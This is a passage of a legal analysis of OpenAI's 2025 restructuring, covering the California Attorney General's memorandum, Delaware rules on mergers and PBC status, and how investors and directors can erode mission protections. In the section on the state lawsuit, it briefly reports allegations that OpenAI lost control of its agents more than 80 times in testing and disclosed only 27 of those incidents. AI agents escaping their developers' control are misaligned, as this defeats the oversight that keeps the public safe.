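The memorandum is an agreement between the attorney general and the nonprofit. OpenAI Group PBC is not a party, although many of the promises concern what the PBC will do. If the PBC fails to publish a report, the California Attorney General would most naturally proceed against the nonprofit for not making it do so. (The person who signed for the nonprofit was a deputy general counsel at one of OpenAI's for-profit subsidiaries, which says something about how separate the two were.)

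Disputes under the agreement go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Both sides accepted its jurisdiction in advance, so OpenAI can't delay a case by arguing that it belongs in Delaware. The agreement has no end date, and neither side can terminate it without the other's written consent. OpenAI therefore can't withdraw on its own, but a later attorney general could agree to release it.

The memorandum's wording leaves some room for argument about whether its terms are promises. It introduces them as "Representations", a word lawyers use for statements of fact, but then adds "It is therefore agreed". A court can order OpenAI to keep a promise, but if a term is only a representation, the attorney general's complaint would be that OpenAI misled the office. Most of the terms use "will" or "shall" to describe future conduct, so a judge would probably treat them as promises.

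Attorney General Bonta agreed not to object on condition that OpenAI had left out no material facts, and on the basis that the deal was financially fair to the nonprofit. His office relied "expressly and solely" on what OpenAI had told it and waived none of its rights. If OpenAI had hidden something important, Bonta or a successor could argue that the state's consent no longer held. Unwinding a company of this size years later would be extremely difficult, so threatening to do so would mostly help the state win new concessions.

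The memorandum specifies no penalty for a breach, whereas California's AI safety law, SB 53, allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its own published safety framework. The memorandum also isn't a court order, so breaking it isn't contempt of court. The attorney general would have to sue, prove the breach and ask a judge to order compliance. Members of the public aren't parties to the memorandum and don't appear to have a right to enforce it.

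The attorney general's office does get regular information. Senior people from the PBC must be available to meet its staff every quarter, and members of the nonprofit's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available twice a year. OpenAI must also make sure the office gets timely information about the company's operations and its progress towards the mission. These meetings could alert the attorney general to a problem before it becomes a lawsuit, but only if the attorney general uses them well.

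### Compliance in the first year

Outsiders can check only some of the undertakings. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain reviewed each one and marked many "presumed compliant" because it had seen no evidence either way. The table shows the status of several that can be checked at least in part.

| Undertaking | What was publicly known by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Yearly public report on progress towards the mission | None by September |
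| A second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board | Paul Christiano, appointed on 9 September |
| Regular meetings with the attorney general | Nothing about their number or content |
| Independent majority on the PBC's board | Altman is the only employee, but several others have business ties to OpenAI |
| Three PBC committees made up only of independent directors | No confirmation that they exist |

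The first annual report matters most because it could supply much of the other missing information. The memorandum sets no date for it, but "at least annually" most naturally meant by 28 October 2026, a year after the restructuring. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to explain in the report when the SSC had delayed models, what the committee had known before the attack on Hugging Face, and how directors handle their conflicting loyalties. The undertaking requires none of these explanations, only reports that "demonstrate" progress, and a company could meet that wording with a list of achievements.

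Since Christiano's appointment, two of the nonprofit's eleven directors, he and Kolter, serve only on its board, and the other nine also sit on the company's, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard by critics of the restructuring. The scorecard calls this the "bare minimum", but it may fall slightly short of California's terms if they are read strictly. Delaware's wording allows the second nonprofit-only director to be a newcomer, while California's requires "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter. If "current" refers to October 2025, an existing director should have left the company's board. The word could also mean anyone who is a director when the deadline arrives, and there is no public sign that Bonta has objected. A newcomer with Christiano's views on risk is arguably worth more to the mission than an existing director who gave up a second seat.

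The test of independence is weak because the PBC's board applies it to its own members. *Not For Private Gain* counted six of the nonprofit's ten directors at the time as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor, the chair, runs a company that builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run financial companies that are large OpenAI customers. *OpenAI Report Card* adds that, about two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all had personal stakes.

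The scorecard calls such deals self-dealing. A contract with a company that a director partly owns is lawful if the terms are fair and people without a stake approve it, even for a charity under *Oberly*. The PBC, not the nonprofit, made these contracts, so charity law applies to them even less directly. They are more useful as evidence about the directors, because a board whose members earn money when OpenAI grows will find it easier to believe that growth is good for humanity.

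The nonprofit's own spending is charitable in the ordinary sense, but its record is mixed. In March 2026 it planned to spend at least $1 billion within a year. Not For Private Gain noted that this was under 1% of the nonprofit's assets, while a private foundation would have to pay out 5%. The coalition also questioned the nonprofit's part in RAISE US, a programme to help workers adapt to AI. Other technology companies appeared to fund the programme from their for-profit arms, but at OpenAI the charity was the founding partner. If the PBC would otherwise have paid, the charity's money saved investors an expense, which charity law exists partly to prevent. The amount is probably small relative to the nonprofit's wealth.

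### The states' response to the Hugging Face attack

After the attack of July 2026, officials who had no part in the restructuring became involved. In August, 15 states wrote to OpenAI to demand an explanation, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Alabama then issued a subpoena, which the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced on 21 August.

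The two states that had approved the new structure then investigated OpenAI. Bonta opened California's investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month, as Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Delaware also served a subpoena, according to Baker (2026) in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*.

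On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. He accuses them of testing, without adequate safeguards, models they knew to be dangerous, and of misleading the public about it. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he blames an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

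These are allegations, and OpenAI disputes how they portray the company. Drew Pusateri, a company spokesperson, said that the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem every major laboratory has found, and that OpenAI had published detailed technical reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

Bonta brought the case under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which apply to businesses generally, so he could bring much the same suit against Anthropic. To sue under charity law, he would have had to show that the nonprofit's directors had failed in their duty, and they could have answered that they had made an honest judgment or had never heard of the June alert. Under the unfair competition law, he can focus on what OpenAI did and what it told the public.

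That law also allows penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two defendants together would owe at most $400,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. But California courts have sometimes counted each misled customer as a violation, and a million misled customers could mean $2.5 billion per defendant. Bonta is also asking for any profits from the alleged violations and for orders that would change how OpenAI tests its models. Those orders could constrain the company more than anything in the memorandum.

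The suit is still relevant to the undertakings. If Bonta proves that OpenAI put growth ahead of safety, he will have much of the evidence needed to claim that its directors ignored the rule against weighing stockholders' profit in safety decisions. He also alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and some redacted messages. If true, that is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promise to keep his office informed about its operations. He can make either argument despite the memorandum, because both sides reserved their rights in any other litigation.

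### Releasing a model against safety advice

If OpenAI's directors made Decision B, charity law would allow a suit by someone who hadn't profited from the release. Jennings or Bonta could claim that the nonprofit's directors had failed to use their powers for the mission. Bonta could also claim a breach of the memorandum if the PBC had gone ahead without the SSC's approval.

Either attorney general would first have to find out that executives had overruled their safety staff. The executives are unlikely to volunteer this, and a quarterly meeting might come weeks after the launch. If the SSC outvoted Kolter, he could, as a director, tell the attorneys general the same day. He could also try to sue under *Holt*, though it is unclear whether Delaware's rule applies. An employee could pass on the recommendation but couldn't bring the claim.

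The directors would reply that staying ahead of a careless rival served the mission. If they believed it, they would have a good chance of winning under *Oberly*, because a judge won't choose between two honest views of how to serve the mission. The attorney general would need evidence of another motive, such as a director's personal stake in a customer waiting for the model. Without such evidence, charity law gives the directors almost as much freedom as an ordinary board, as long as they use it for the nonprofit's purpose.

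A judge who found a breach could remove the nonprofit's directors or order them to reconsider their decision without regard to profit. An order to withdraw the model would be more useful but harder to get, especially in time to matter. Bonta took almost four months to file his suit after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, which was quick for such a complex case. A model released in July would have had millions of users by then, and quite possibly a successor.

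## What survives an amendment, a merger or a sale

Mission clauses, special shares and committee vetoes are written into documents that somebody has the power to change. OpenAI's early investors agreed in the LLC's operating agreement that the mission came before their profits. That agreement stopped governing the business when OpenAI Group PBC replaced the LLC in October 2025, so nobody had to breach the term to end it. How long a promise lasts depends on who must consent to its removal, and Delaware law provides several ways to remove one.

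### Who must consent

| Step | Consent that Delaware law requires by default |
|---|---|
| Amending an LLC's operating agreement | Whoever the agreement names, or every member if it names nobody |
| Merging an LLC | Members with more than half of the profits |
| Amending a corporation's certificate, including to end PBC status | The board, a majority of all votes, and a majority of any class whose special rights the amendment would harm |
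| Merging a corporation | The board and a majority of all votes |
| Selling all or substantially all of a corporation's assets | The board and a majority of all votes |
| Turning into another state's corporation | The board and a majority of all votes |

A corporation's board has to act first on any amendment, merger or sale. Even investors with 90% of the votes can't amend the certificate or sell the company unless the directors propose it. The right to appoint directors, which OpenAI's nonprofit and Anthropic's trust hold, therefore also protects the terms of the certificate.

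If an LLC's operating agreement doesn't mention amendments, every member must consent to a change, so even the smallest member has a veto. Companies with many investors usually let the manager or a majority amend the agreement instead. A manager who can amend it alone can remove the mission clause at any time. A merger can also change the agreement without the consents the amendment clause requires, unless that clause expressly covers mergers.

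A company that sells its assets keeps its certificate, including the mission clause, while the buyer gets the models. A company that survives a merger inherits the old companies' contracts, so an agreement like the one giving OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee its veto would normally continue, but an asset buyer takes on only the obligations it accepts. Stockholders may not get a vote on an asset sale, because Delaware law requires one only when a company sells all or "substantially all" of its assets, and courts read that phrase narrowly. In 2004 the Court of Chancery let the newspaper company Hollinger International sell the Telegraph group, roughly half of its value, without a stockholder vote.

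A Delaware corporation used to need every stockholder's consent to move to another state by converting directly. Delaware reduced this to a majority in 2022. In *Maffei v. Palkon* (2025), the Delaware Supreme Court applied the business judgment rule to TripAdvisor's planned move to Nevada, where directors are harder to sue. A PBC that leaves Delaware may become a PBC under its new state's law or an ordinary company.

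### Leaving PBC status

Until 2020, a Delaware PBC needed two-thirds of its outstanding votes to give up its status, change its stated benefit, or merge in a way that turned its shares into shares of an ordinary company. Delaware's legislature then removed the two-thirds requirement, so a majority is now enough. A foundation with 34% of the votes could once have blocked these changes by itself, but now it needs half.

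The old threshold had a drawback, since companies hesitate to adopt a form they may be unable to leave. Founders who want the protection can still write a two-thirds requirement into the certificate, and they should apply it to mergers as well. Under Delaware law, removing that requirement then takes a two-thirds vote.

At Anthropic, the founders' special share carries 50.1% of the general vote, so under the default rules the founders alone could supply the majority needed to end PBC status. The board would still have to propose the change, and the trust elects most of the directors.

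xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, shows how quietly a company can leave. Musk created it in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's equivalent of a PBC. In August 2025, CNBC reported from state records that xAI had dropped the status by May 2024. At that time Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. xAI merged with his social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX, his rocket company, bought the combined business in February 2026.

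Nothing public indicates that outside investors demanded the change. Musk controlled the company, so the episode is better evidence of a founder's power than of investors' leverage. Even if xAI had kept its benefit clause until 2026, SpaceX, as sole shareholder, could have deleted it after the purchase.

### Why the words "by merger" matter

Delaware gives a class of shares a separate vote on amendments that would harm it. Suppose a company has 90 million ordinary shares and 10 million mission shares, each with one vote, and the mission shares carry a veto over selling the company. An amendment that removes the veto needs at least 50,000,001 votes overall, including at least 5,000,001 from the mission shares, so the ordinary stockholders can't pass it alone.

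The board could instead merge the company into an empty subsidiary whose certificate contains no veto. By default, the law requires only the overall majority for a merger, which the ordinary stockholders can supply. Everyone then exchanges old shares for new ones, and the mission shares disappear.

In *Warner Communications v. Chris-Craft Industries* (1989), the Court of Chancery accepted this kind of reasoning. A subsidiary of Chris-Craft held preferred stock in Warner, the film and music company. Warner's certificate required holders of two-thirds of that stock to approve any change to the certificate that harmed them as a class. When Warner merged with a subsidiary of Time, the holders had to exchange their stock for new preferred stock in Time. Chancellor William Allen held that they had no separate vote, because any harm came from the merger and not from an amendment. The drafters had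 used language close to that of the statute on amendments, which doesn't cover mergers.

*Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998) had similar facts and the opposite result. Avatex planned to merge into a shell company called Xetava, which would take over the Avatex name and give the preferred stockholders common stock. But Avatex's certificate required a two-thirds class vote on harmful amendments "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise". The Delaware Supreme Court held that those words gave the preferred stockholders a class vote on the merger.

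Both groups were protecting money, but a court would read the terms of a mission share the same way. A founder who reserves a veto over amendments but not over mergers may therefore have protected very little.

### Ben & Jerry's

When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to leave the social mission to an independent board. Nine of the board's 11 seats were held by "Class I" directors, who chose their own successors. According to Fried and Reiter, the board had primary responsibility for the social mission and the integrity of the brand, and could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in ways that damaged it. Unilever controlled finance and operations and appointed the chief executive.

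The arrangement lasted about two decades without a public dispute. In July 2021 the company announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract, because the board objected to sales in the occupied territories. Unilever settled the licensee's lawsuit a year later by transferring the local business to him outright, with the rights to the Hebrew and Arabic brand names. The board, which had claimed control over the licence, sued over the transfer and then settled, so no court decided whether Unilever had the right to transfer the business.

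A second lawsuit followed in 2024, over censorship and missed payments. In December 2025 Unilever separated its ice-cream brands into a new company, Magnum, and the dispute shifted to who could sit on the board. Section 6.14 of the merger agreement bars Unilever from removing a Class I director unless a majority of the independent directors ask for it in writing, as quoted in a court filing on the Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Refutation of Allegations Against A Mittal and Foundation* (2026). Rather than remove directors directly, Magnum changed the bylaws to impose a nine-year term limit that counted past service, which made the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others ineligible. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. By 23 January 2026 six of the eight directors had left, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged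 Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

Magnum maintains that its changes are "wholly aligned with the merger agreement", in a statement quoted in VermontBiz's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation wins court ruling in lawsuit against Unilever/Magnum*. The directors had a right to consent to removals but lost their seats through an eligibility rule. Their complaint closely resembles that of the Warner stockholders.

On 21 August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel of the federal court in Manhattan dismissed seven of the suit's ten claims and part of an eighth. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026), he held that the merger agreement's "plain meaning" gave neither the Class I directors nor the company's charitable foundation a right to sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. He let the directors challenge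 the new eligibility rules and, on their own behalf, pursue the missed payments. He also replaced Unilever with Magnum as the main defendant.

Five days later, Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace the foundation. Co-founder Ben Cohen told Wells-Spackman (2026), in *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, that the company had appointed the directors improperly. A company spokesperson said the appointments gave the company the right governance under the merger agreement.

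The term limit may still prove unlawful, so the case doesn't show that an owner can freely dismantle such a board. Fried and Reiter also argue that the directors went beyond the historical mission they had agreed to protect, which complicates the example. The ruling on standing is more useful to other companies. The directors had written authority over the mission for 26 years, but the drafters hadn't given them the company's right to sue. The SSC's veto at OpenAI avoids that problem because the nonprofit is a party to the contract.

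### What OpenAI's nonprofit can veto

Under paragraph 7 of the California Attorney General's memorandum, OpenAI Group PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval for six things, as long as the nonprofit holds Class N stock:

1. Amending its corporate governance guidelines.
2. Amending Article III of its certificate, which contains the mission and the mission-only clause.
3. Agreeing to a "Deemed Liquidation Event", a term that usually covers mergers and sales that transfer control, or to a sale of material assets.
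4. Issuing more Class N stock.
5. Creating other shares that vote for directors, with exceptions for Class B stock.
6. Changing the certificate or bylaws, "including by way of merger or otherwise", in a way that disproportionately harms the nonprofit's rights as holder of Class N stock.

The third right goes further than the default law, since assets can be material without being substantially all of the company's assets. The sixth follows the lesson of *Avatex*.

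However, the second right, which protects the mission, lacks the words about mergers. Suppose the PBC merged into a subsidiary with the same stockholders but no mission-only clause. A lawyer could cite *Warner* and argue that nobody had amended Article III. The presence of those words in the sixth right would support the argument, because judges tend to assume that drafters who include a phrase in one place omit it elsewhere on purpose. The sixth right itself might not cover such a merger, since losing a rule about safety doesn't obviously harm one class of stock more than another. The third right might not cover it either, if the owners stayed the same.

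The gap may be smaller than it looks. The memorandum leaves the details to "definitive documents", which could define an amendment to include a merger. More importantly, the PBC's board, which the nonprofit appoints and can dismiss, would have to approve the merger. But that protects the mission only if the nonprofit's directors object to the merger, and most of them also sit on the PBC's board.

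#### Giving up the shares

The nonprofit's board can also give up the Class N stock, and with it all six approval rights and the right to appoint the PBC's directors. No stockholder or official has to agree.

Paragraph 19 requires the nonprofit to give the attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of the PBC, a change to the mission in the PBC's certificate, an amendment that removes or materially reduces the Class N rights, or a move of either organisation's headquarters out of California. The list doesn't mention surrendering the shares. Not For Private Gain describes the duty too broadly, as covering any transaction that narrows the nonprofit's rights over the PBC.

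The attorney general would have a good argument that a surrender is a change of control, because the power to choose the board would pass to other stockholders. The nonprofit might answer that it had given something up without "consenting" to anything. Adding the missing words now would be easier than arguing about them during a deal.

The list doesn't cover a change in the state of incorporation either. OpenAI Group PBC could become a Nevada corporation and keep its San Francisco headquarters. It would owe notice if the new certificate changed the mission or weakened the Class N stock, but apparently not for the move alone.

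To stop a transaction after receiving notice, the attorney general would have to persuade a judge, probably by arguing that the nonprofit's directors were breaching their duty to its purpose. Three weeks is a short time to prepare such a case, given that the 2025 review took about a year. Under paragraph 20, however, the period doesn't start until the notice contains all the material facts, so an attorney general who thinks the notice is incomplete can gain some time. The paragraph also lets the office hire experts at the nonprofit's expense.

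The nonprofit would struggle to justify giving up control for nothing, since control is a valuable charitable asset. If it gave up control for a fair price, it would face the question raised in the *Queen of Angels* hospital case of whether a charity may exchange its main activity for money to spend on other good works.

### Inflection and deals without a sale

In March 2024 Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, two co-founders of the AI company Inflection, along with most of its roughly 70 employees. Microsoft also took a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's models. Press reports put the total payment at about $650 million, most of it for the licence, and said investors would recover their money with a modest gain. Inflection remained a PBC, with a new chief executive and a new plan to sell AI tools to businesses.

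Inflection's certificate didn't change, but most of the people who carried out its purpose left. Inflection's board had to agree to the licence, and each employee had to accept a new job. The deal probably didn't count as a sale of substantially all the assets, because the company kept its technology and employees aren't assets. Britain's competition regulator treated the deal as a merger under competition law and cleared it that September, but corporate law has no equivalent rule for deals that aren't structured as mergers.

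OpenAI's approval rights might not stop such a deal either. The third right covers a sale of material assets, and a non-exclusive licence isn't obviously a sale. The SSC could probably intervene if the licence handed over a powerful model's weights, because it is responsible for their security, but it couldn't stop the researchers from leaving. California generally refuses to enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor, and OpenAI's staff came close to moving to Microsoft together in November 2023.

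### The duty to get the best price

Directors who decide to sell an ordinary company lose much of their usual freedom under *Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes* (1986), a case about the takeover of a cosmetics company. Revlon's directors preferred the investment firm Forstmann Little to a hostile bidder, Ronald Perelman, and gave Forstmann an option to buy two divisions cheaply. The Delaware Supreme Court held that once the company was for sale, the directors had become "auctioneers" who had to seek the best price for the stockholders and couldn't favour a bidder to protect other people.

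The duty applies when a board sells the company for cash or transfers control to a single owner. It doesn't require a board to put the company up for sale. In *Air Products v. Airgas* (2011), William Chandler, the judge in the craigslist case, let Airgas keep its poison pill against an all-cash offer of $70 a share because the directors reasonably believed the company was worth more. But Airgas's directors were defending the stockholders' long-term value, not a culture, as craigslist's had been.

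A duty to get the highest price is hard to reconcile with the balancing that the PBC statute requires. No court had addressed the conflict until July 2026, when Vice Chancellor Cook (2026) ruled on a dispute at MPower, a PBC that lends to international students, in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*

MPower needed at least $17 million in cash by 31 January 2025 to comply with its loan terms. Two funds that already held 25.5% of its stock and nearly $109 million of its debt offered $20 million, on condition that they could convert the old debt into shares. The final price was $2.25 a share, compared with $15.50 in the last funding round in 2021. Conversion would raise the funds' stake to nearly 85%. Stockholders with more than half the shares asked for a vote but didn't get one. A committee of three independent directors approved the deal in March, and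 stockholders with nearly 30% of the shares sued.

Cook held that PBC directors have no duty to maximise the price in a sale of control. He left open whether courts should still examine such deals more closely than ordinary decisions, by asking whether the directors' balancing was reasonable. He didn't need to decide this because the stockholders had failed to overcome section 365(b), which protects informed and disinterested balancing. They conceded that the committee had no conflict. They complained that it should have searched harder for a better deal, but Fenwick's *Delaware Court of Chancery Exempts PBC Directors from Revlon Duties* (2026) explains that this complaint concerned only the stockholders' money and ignored the other interests directors must weigh.

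This is one trial court's decision, but its reading of the statute is natural and will probably influence later cases. Under that reading, a PBC's board may accept a lower bid from a buyer who will protect the mission, but it may equally choose a higher bidder who won't. MPower's directors transferred control over the objections of most stockholders, and the funds gained the right to appoint seven directors and to veto changes to the company's documents. The same rule would have protected the directors against a stockholder who was worried about MPower's students rather than money.

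OpenAI's nonprofit is better protected against losing control this way. The PBC can issue shares to its lenders, but it needs the nonprofit's approval to give them new Class N stock or to create most other kinds of stock that vote for directors.

### The $97.4 billion bid

On 10 February 2025 a group led by Musk and xAI offered $97.4 billion for all the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit, including its control of the business. OpenAI was then planning to end that control. According to Not For Private Gain, the nonprofit would have received a stake in the new company reportedly worth about $30 billion, less than a third of the bid.

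The nonprofit's board unanimously rejected the bid four days later. Bret Taylor, the chair, said that OpenAI was not for sale and called the bid an attempt to disrupt the competition. Musk's lawyers had told the court that he would withdraw it if OpenAI halted its conversion, which suggests that he made the bid partly to put a price on the nonprofit's control.

*Revlon* didn't apply because a charity has no stockholders to receive the best price. The charity's directors could refuse any sum if they believed that selling to Musk would harm the mission. But they couldn't easily use that reasoning to justify giving OpenAI's own investors control at a low price. Musk's $97.4 billion offer was a poor measure of market value because he was a competitor who was suing OpenAI, but directors who then accepted much less would still have had to explain to two attorneys general why the charity was better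 off.

### Selling to a buyer who would drop the mission

In Decision C, a buyer who openly intends to run the company for profit alone bids far more than the shares would otherwise fetch.

An LLC agreement like OpenAI's old one would let the manager refuse an offer to buy the company. Investors who had accepted that the company might never make a profit would struggle to argue that it had to take the money. But the same agreement might also let the manager accept, and a mission clause does little to prevent a sale if the people who control the manager want the money. OpenAI's old LLC had a further safeguard because a nonprofit controlled the manager and had to answer to the attorneys general for any sale.

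The directors of an ordinary corporation could also refuse, if they honestly thought the company was worth more in the long run. They could keep a poison pill in place while the buyer tried to elect new directors. They would have less discretion if they decided to sell. Suppose the buyer offered $100 a share in cash and a rival who promised to keep the safety team offered $90. Under *Revlon* the board would have to take the $100, unless the lower bid was better for stockholders in some other way, such as being much more likely to close.

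A PBC's board could choose the $90. Under Cook's ruling, that decision would only have to pass the statute's lenient balancing test. The board could take the $100 on the same terms, even if its executives held stock and would earn more. Stockholders who sued on the company's behalf to defend its mission would usually lose the right to sue when the buyer cashed out their shares.

Someone outside the rival would also need the power to enforce its promise. After buying all the shares, the rival could end the company's PBC status by its own vote. If the merger agreement promised to keep the safety team, the board should give a named outsider the right to sue over that promise, list the available remedies, and prohibit any change to the outsider's role. Ben & Jerry's directors are still litigating over what their agreement left out. At Anthropic, a buyer would first need the board's approval and,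 under the default rules, the founders' votes.

A buyer could acquire every share of OpenAI Group PBC except the nonprofit's and still be unable to appoint a director. A merger would need the nonprofit's approval, and the attorney general would receive 21 days' notice. The PBC's directors might not be allowed to consider the price, because selling a leading AI laboratory to someone who intends to drop its mission looks like a safety issue.

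The nonprofit's directors would be the most tempted to sell. Based on the October 2025 shareholdings, the nonprofit would receive $260 billion from a $1 trillion bid. The directors could argue that spending this money on safety research would do more for humanity than controlling one company among several. An attorney general who disagreed would have to ask a court to stop the sale before it closed, because once the buyer had combined the laboratory with its own, the two would be very hard to separate.

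## What investors can obtain by bargaining

A charter's legal terms may matter less than they seem, because a veto protects a company's mission only while its holder is willing to use it. A company that builds advanced AI spends far more than it earns, so it has to keep raising money from investors, who can ask for new terms each time. The veto holder can usually waive the terms that protect the mission, and one who refuses may end up in control of a company that can't afford to train its next model.

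This can happen without anyone breaking a promise. OpenAI's early investors agreed to put the mission ahead of returns on the money they had already invested, but they never agreed to invest more. The argument assumes that the company needs the money, that it can't get it elsewhere on better terms, and that the guardian can give way without anyone else's consent.

### The staff and the board in November 2023

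OpenAI's nonprofit board acted within its legal powers when it dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. Five days later it agreed to reinstate him because most of the staff were ready to follow him to Microsoft. Many of them also had money at stake. Investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital were about to buy employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and they would have been unlikely to go ahead if the company had fallen apart.

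In return for the directors reinstating him, Altman accepted an outside investigation, and he and Greg Brockman lost their seats on the board. The law firm WilmerHale investigated and concluded in March 2024 that his conduct had not required his removal, and he rejoined the board. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer seat, which it kept until July 2024.

The decisive threat came from employees, so the episode is weaker evidence about the power of investors' money. The directors had also told the staff very little about their reasons. A board that stopped a model and showed staff alarming test results might keep the support of more employees.

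### Conditions on new money

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion, then the largest venture capital round ever. According to Fortune (2024), other investors may have stayed away because of the company's structure and its caps on profit. Those who did invest protected themselves with a term that, according to press reports citing the deal documents, would turn their money into debt unless OpenAI restructured within two years. OpenAI would have to repay a debt, whereas it had warned investors in its operating agreement that they might get nothing back.

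In March 2025, SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, but disclosed that the amount could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. If the nonprofit's board had refused to restructure, OpenAI could have lost $20 billion in new money and owed $6.6 billion that it had treated as equity.

Conditions like these avoid a mission clause without breaching it. The investors could not have demanded a restructuring as owners, because they had no vote on one, but they could ask for anything they liked as a condition of investing more money.

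OpenAI had apparently begun to loosen the caps before either deal. Press reports in 2023 described terms under which the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, doubling in less than four years.

### Who received what in October 2025

The restructuring replaced the capped interests with ordinary stock. The table combines figures from OpenAI, Not For Private Gain and Fortune (2025).

| Party | Before | After |
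|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit | Reportedly about 2% of the equity, all profits above the caps, and full control of management | 26% of the stock (about $130 billion), a warrant for more, the right to appoint directors, and a veto on safety |
| Microsoft | A capped share of profits, exclusive cloud rights, and a licence that excluded AGI | About 27% of the stock ($135 billion) without a cap, and access to OpenAI's models until 2032, including AGI |
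| Staff and other investors | Capped shares of profits | 47% of the stock, without caps |

Microsoft, for its part, gave up most of its exclusive cloud rights and any claim to the technology in OpenAI's consumer hardware. In return, it got the stock, the longer licence and a commitment from OpenAI to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

Microsoft's access to AGI was probably the nonprofit's largest loss apart from the caps. While Microsoft's licence excluded AGI, OpenAI could have decided not to commercialise it at all, if that was best for humanity, as Not For Private Gain notes. The exclusion was also useful in negotiations, because Microsoft had to worry that the nonprofit's board would declare that OpenAI had reached AGI. (The board's discretion may already have been narrower than it looked. According to press reports, a 2023 agreement between the companies linked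 AGI to systems that could earn about $100 billion in profit.)

Under the October 2025 terms, an independent panel must verify any claim by OpenAI that it has reached AGI. Microsoft keeps its access to the models whatever the panel decides. But its rights to OpenAI's confidential methods for developing models end when the panel verifies AGI or in 2030, whichever comes first. Microsoft also receives a share of OpenAI's revenue only until AGI, and until then its cloud service has the exclusive right to host the interface through which developers use OpenAI's models.

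The nonprofit's share grew substantially during the negotiations. In January 2025 its proposed stake was reportedly worth about $30 billion, which Not For Private Gain put at between 9% and 19% of the company, depending on the valuation used. By September, OpenAI was promising more than $100 billion. Part of the increase came from the company's rising value. At the October valuation of about $500 billion, 9% to 19% would have been worth $45 billion to $95 billion, so the larger share accounted for $35 billion to $85 billion of the nonprofit's final stake of about $130 billion.

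### What the profit caps were worth

Public figures are not enough to determine whether $130 billion and a warrant were a fair price for what the nonprofit gave up. OpenAI has not published the caps that applied to each round, how much profit it would have had to pay out before investors reached them, or the full terms of the warrant. Even someone with all those numbers would have to guess OpenAI's future profits, since a right to everything above the caps could be worth a fortune but pays nothing unless profits are enormous.

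An invented example shows how much depends on the missing numbers. Suppose the nonprofit would have received 2% of all payouts until investors reached their caps, and all payouts after that. The table compares those terms with a flat 26%, ignoring the warrant, later share sales and the years before payment.

| Total OpenAI ever pays out | Old terms, if investors reach their caps at $1 trillion of payouts | Old terms, if they reach them at $5 trillion | New terms |
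|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1.02 trillion | $40 billion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.02 trillion | $5.1 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

If OpenAI pays out $2 trillion, the nonprofit gets either about half or about thirteen times what it would have received under the old terms, depending on how high the caps were. The comparison also depends heavily on small chances of huge profits. With the higher caps, if OpenAI will pay out either $500 billion or $10 trillion, the old terms are worth more on average when the chance of $10 trillion is above about 5%.

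Critics who expect AGI to be extraordinarily profitable think the nonprofit made a terrible trade. Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that it had held most of the company's profit interests and swapped them for a 26% stake. That is plausible if one expects profits far above the caps, but the figures needed to settle the question are private.

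Aguilar and Bracy (2026) wrote in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that no independent appraiser had confirmed that the nonprofit received fair value, and that a court or regulator could still order OpenAI to transfer more stock to it. They belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic groups. OpenAI says independent financial advisers helped the nonprofit's board, and Delaware's attorney general hired her own investment bank. Someone therefore probably checked the price, but the public hasn't been able to see the calculations.

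A smaller claim that pays sooner can also be worth more to a charity. A charity that wants to reduce the dangers of AGI can do little with profits it will receive only after AGI arrives. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) emphasised that the nonprofit now had a route to large resources before then, and announced that it would commit $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI.

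### OpenAI's case for ordinary shares

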